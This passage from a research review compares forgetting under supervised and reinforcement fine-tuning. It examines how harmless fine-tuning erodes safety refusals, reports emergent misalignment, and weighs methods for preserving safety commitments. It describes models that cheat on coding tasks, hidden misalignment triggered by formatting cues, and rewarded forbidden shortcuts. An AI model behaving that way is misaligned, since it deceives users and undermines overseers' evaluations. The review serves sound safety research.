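Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, gives the correct answer X 30% of the time and an equally correct answer Y 10% of the time. The closest model that is always correct raises the probabilities of X and Y in proportion, to 75% and 25%. A supervised dataset might contain only Y, and a model that fits it exactly always answers Y. The new model's divergence from the old is 0.92 nats in the first case and 2.30 in the second, although both new models are always correct.

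Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the closest always-correct model, provided that the number of possible answers is finite and the available models form a convex set. Neural networks do not generally form such a set. The theorem also uses divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting. Their experiments support the explanation more directly. In the image network, supervised training on correct labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

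*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in models with up to eight billion parameters. The table gives the gain in accuracy on the new task and the average drop on five other tests, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
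| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

They attribute the difference to training on the model's own outputs. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for diverging from the original model, but removing it had little effect in most cases. Supervised training on answers written by the original model still caused severe forgetting, but it caused little or no forgetting when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Divergence from the original model predicted forgetting less well here than in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments,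 with a correlation of 0.52. In a simulation, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new behaviour was very different from anything the model already did.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn this picture into theorems. Their model produces old behaviour with probability β and new behaviour with probability 1 − β. In the simplest case, the two behaviours do not overlap and the model already represents both perfectly, so training changes only β. Supervised training on new data alone then minimises

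log(1/(1 − β)),

which is lowest at β = 0. The old behaviour disappears, although the model knows exactly how to produce it. They represent reinforcement learning as moving towards a target that gives the old behaviour a share α. This minimises

β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − α)),

which is lowest at β = α. The old behaviour survives because the target includes it, so the theorem takes for granted that someone has specified what to keep.

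If replay makes a fraction λ of the supervised data show the old behaviour, training ends at β = λ. In reinforcement learning, replay leaves the best β unchanged but ensures that the old behaviour appears in training. Without replay, if the old behaviour makes up 1% of answers, about half of all batches of 64 answers contain no example of it.

### Average skill or a rule that must never fail

All three papers are about average behaviour. Chen, Razin and colleagues average the drop over five other tests, two of which concern safety. If accuracy fell by 10 points on one safety test and rose by 2.5 points on each of the other four tests, the average drop would be zero. The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* measure general skills such as reasoning, factual knowledge and programming, but not whether the model refuses harmful requests.

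A small average divergence does not guarantee that a model will keep a rule either. Suppose the old model never breaks a rule, and the new model's average divergence from it is 0.01 nats. The new model could still break the rule 99% of the time on one prompt in 500 and behave exactly as before on all the others. This could happen even if the divergence is measured on prompts where the rule matters. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, such as mathematics questions, where a safety rule may never come up.

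The penalty for diverging from the original model also may not preserve a rule if the reward favours breaking it. In theory, the best model under a penalty of strength c multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/c) and rescales the results. Chen, Razin and colleagues used c = 0.05 and rewards of 0 or 1, so the odds of a rewarded answer rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the only rewarded answer is a forbidden shortcut with an original probability of one in a million, its probability rises to 99.8%. The penalty does not prevent this, although training might never come across so rare an answer.

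Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's model also cannot represent a rule such as "always refuse this kind of request", because it describes overall shares of old and new behaviour and has no prompts. A 1% share of refusals could mean that the learner refuses every harmful request, if these make up 1% of all requests, or that it refuses one in a hundred of them.

### Safety training under later fine-tuning

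In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on ordinary data, without any harmful examples, can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Later work shows that how large the effect is depends on the model, the data and how the effect is measured.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data, then recovered. By the end, both eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. Some of the apparent drop in safety came from errors by the automated judge. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered unsafe requests with a single letter, and the judge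 labelled many of these meaningless answers harmful.

A model may retain its safety training internally but no longer act on it, which still counts as failing to keep a commitment. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a 2026 paper on harmless fine-tuning, the model's internal representation of safety remained, but changes in its later layers disrupted the link between this representation and refusal.

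Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse two ways of protecting safety. The first adds λ times the loss on safety examples to the loss on the new task. Because the original safety data may be unavailable, the examples can come from a substitute dataset. The safety gap is the amount by which the model's average loss on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible loss. They prove that it is at most of order

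1/λ + mismatch between the substitute data and the original data.

The excess loss on the new task is at most λ times a measure of how much the safety answers and the task answers disagree on inputs that appear in both datasets. A larger λ therefore strengthens the safety guarantee but weakens the guarantee for the new task.

The second method keeps the weights within a distance ε of their values after safety training. If the average safety loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in that region, the safety gap grows by at most Lε. In experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model, this method preserved the old behaviour but left the model worse at the new task than the first method did.

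Despite the paper's title, these bounds do not prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, since both losses could be well below them. If no input appears in both datasets, the bound on the excess loss is zero, so a flexible enough model can be safe without doing worse on the new task. The proof of the first safety bound also requires every possible answer to keep some minimum probability, so it cannot show that a model never gives a forbidden answer. The experiments did not measure refusals, because their "safety" data was a collection of general instructions, such as requests for summaries.

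Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose a reason apparently unrelated training can damage safety. They assume that safety depends on a few directions in weight space, and that the new task's gradient is at first orthogonal to them. As training moves the weights, the gradient turns and may begin to push them along those directions.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, that start at zero. Safety requires v to stay at zero, and the safety loss is v²/2. The new task's loss is −u − uv. At the start, training on the new task changes only u, but as u grows, v also increases. After a short training time t, u is about t and v is about t²/2. The safety loss is then about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

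Springer and colleagues derive a fourth-power law of this kind for models in general and call the damage inevitable under their conditions. One condition is that the gradient turns towards the safety directions at or above a certain rate. They did not measure this rate, because doing so for a language model requires too much computation. Their lower bound on the damage also subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, so proving the law requires a tighter bound on that error.

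The example still shows that checking the first gradient is not enough. Removing the v component from every update would protect safety here. In a deep network, the safety directions change, so the projection would also have to change with them. In the paper's experiments on two models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, every fine-tuning dataset made the model more harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results for larger models suggest this does not always happen.

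### Narrow training can change broad behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a problem for any method that protects only behaviour similar to the new data, because the damage can appear on very different inputs.

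Other narrow datasets have had the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised a 70-billion-parameter model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained narrowly on medicine, finance or sport gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on prompts outside those subjects.

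In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the new task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill.

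"Avoided" here means that 720 answers showed no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code. A model could pass this test and still break a rule occasionally. It could also pass if both models had become less safe by the same amount. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also tried several learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong examples of better broad alignment at a similar training loss.

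Adding good data can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. But when the prompt's format resembled the code examples, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code also produced models that looked safe on standard questions but failed on prompts with such formatting cues.

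This kind of spread can still happen with reinforcement learning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) follows up an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly.

### Proposals for keeping commitments

**Constraints during training.** A constraint can guarantee anything the learner can verify after each update. Projection and interval methods protect behaviour on stored examples, under the conditions described earlier. Limiting how far the weights move bounds the average safety loss, but only if the steepness L is known. Measuring L at sampled points does not give a reliable upper limit for a deep network, because the loss could be steeper between those points.

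The constraint must apply to a whole region of inputs to cover unseen ones, as the three corner conditions do in the two-weight model. Interval arithmetic can provide such a constraint for a network when the region is a range of numbers, such as all sensor readings between two limits. Requests for help with fraud do not form such a range, so the method cannot certify that a model will refuse them all.

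**Replay of relevant examples.** If training succeeds, replay guarantees the right behaviour on the replayed examples. The guarantee extends to other inputs only if the examples represent every situation in which the commitment applies. If the substitute data leave out a kind of request that makes up 5% of the original safety data, the mismatch term in Chen, Shen and colleagues' bound is at least of the order of 5%, however large λ is. Good behaviour on the replayed examples is also poor evidence about the violation rate, because the model trained on them. The developer still needs a separate test, and the hidden failures that Dubiński and colleagues found show that it must include unusual contexts.

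**A frozen component.** A developer can leave one part of the system untrained, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers. The filter will always treat a given answer the same way, but it guarantees the commitment only if it was correct to begin with and every answer passes through it. An imperfect filter can let more violations through after later training, even though the filter itself never changes. Suppose it catches 99% of violations, and training raises the model's violation rate from one in 10,000 answers to one in 100. The share of answers that are violations and get past the filter then rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. The filter may also catch a smaller share of the new violations if they look different from the old ones.

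Some training methods use a frozen copy of the old model as a reference. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse one such method, OAPL, whose target is a reweighted version of the copy's behaviour. They find a limit on how much old behaviour it can preserve, which depends on how common that behaviour was in the copy. If the copy already breaks a rule, staying close to the copy preserves the violations too.

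**Written rules outside the weights.** A program can enforce some rules regardless of what the model learns. If a payment system rejects every transfer above $100, the model cannot make a larger one however it is trained, provided that it has no other way to move money and cannot change the program. The guarantee covers all future inputs because it does not depend on how the model responds. But it covers only what the program can check. The model could still make many small transfers, and no simple program can check whether an answer is deceptive.

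Developers can also give a model written rules to read before it answers. Later training leaves the text unchanged but can change how the model responds to it. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the training prompts presented bad behaviour as acceptable, to try to stop that behaviour from spreading to other situations. The models then behaved well on standard questions, but instructions similar in form to the training prompts could trigger misalignment, even when they had the opposite meaning.
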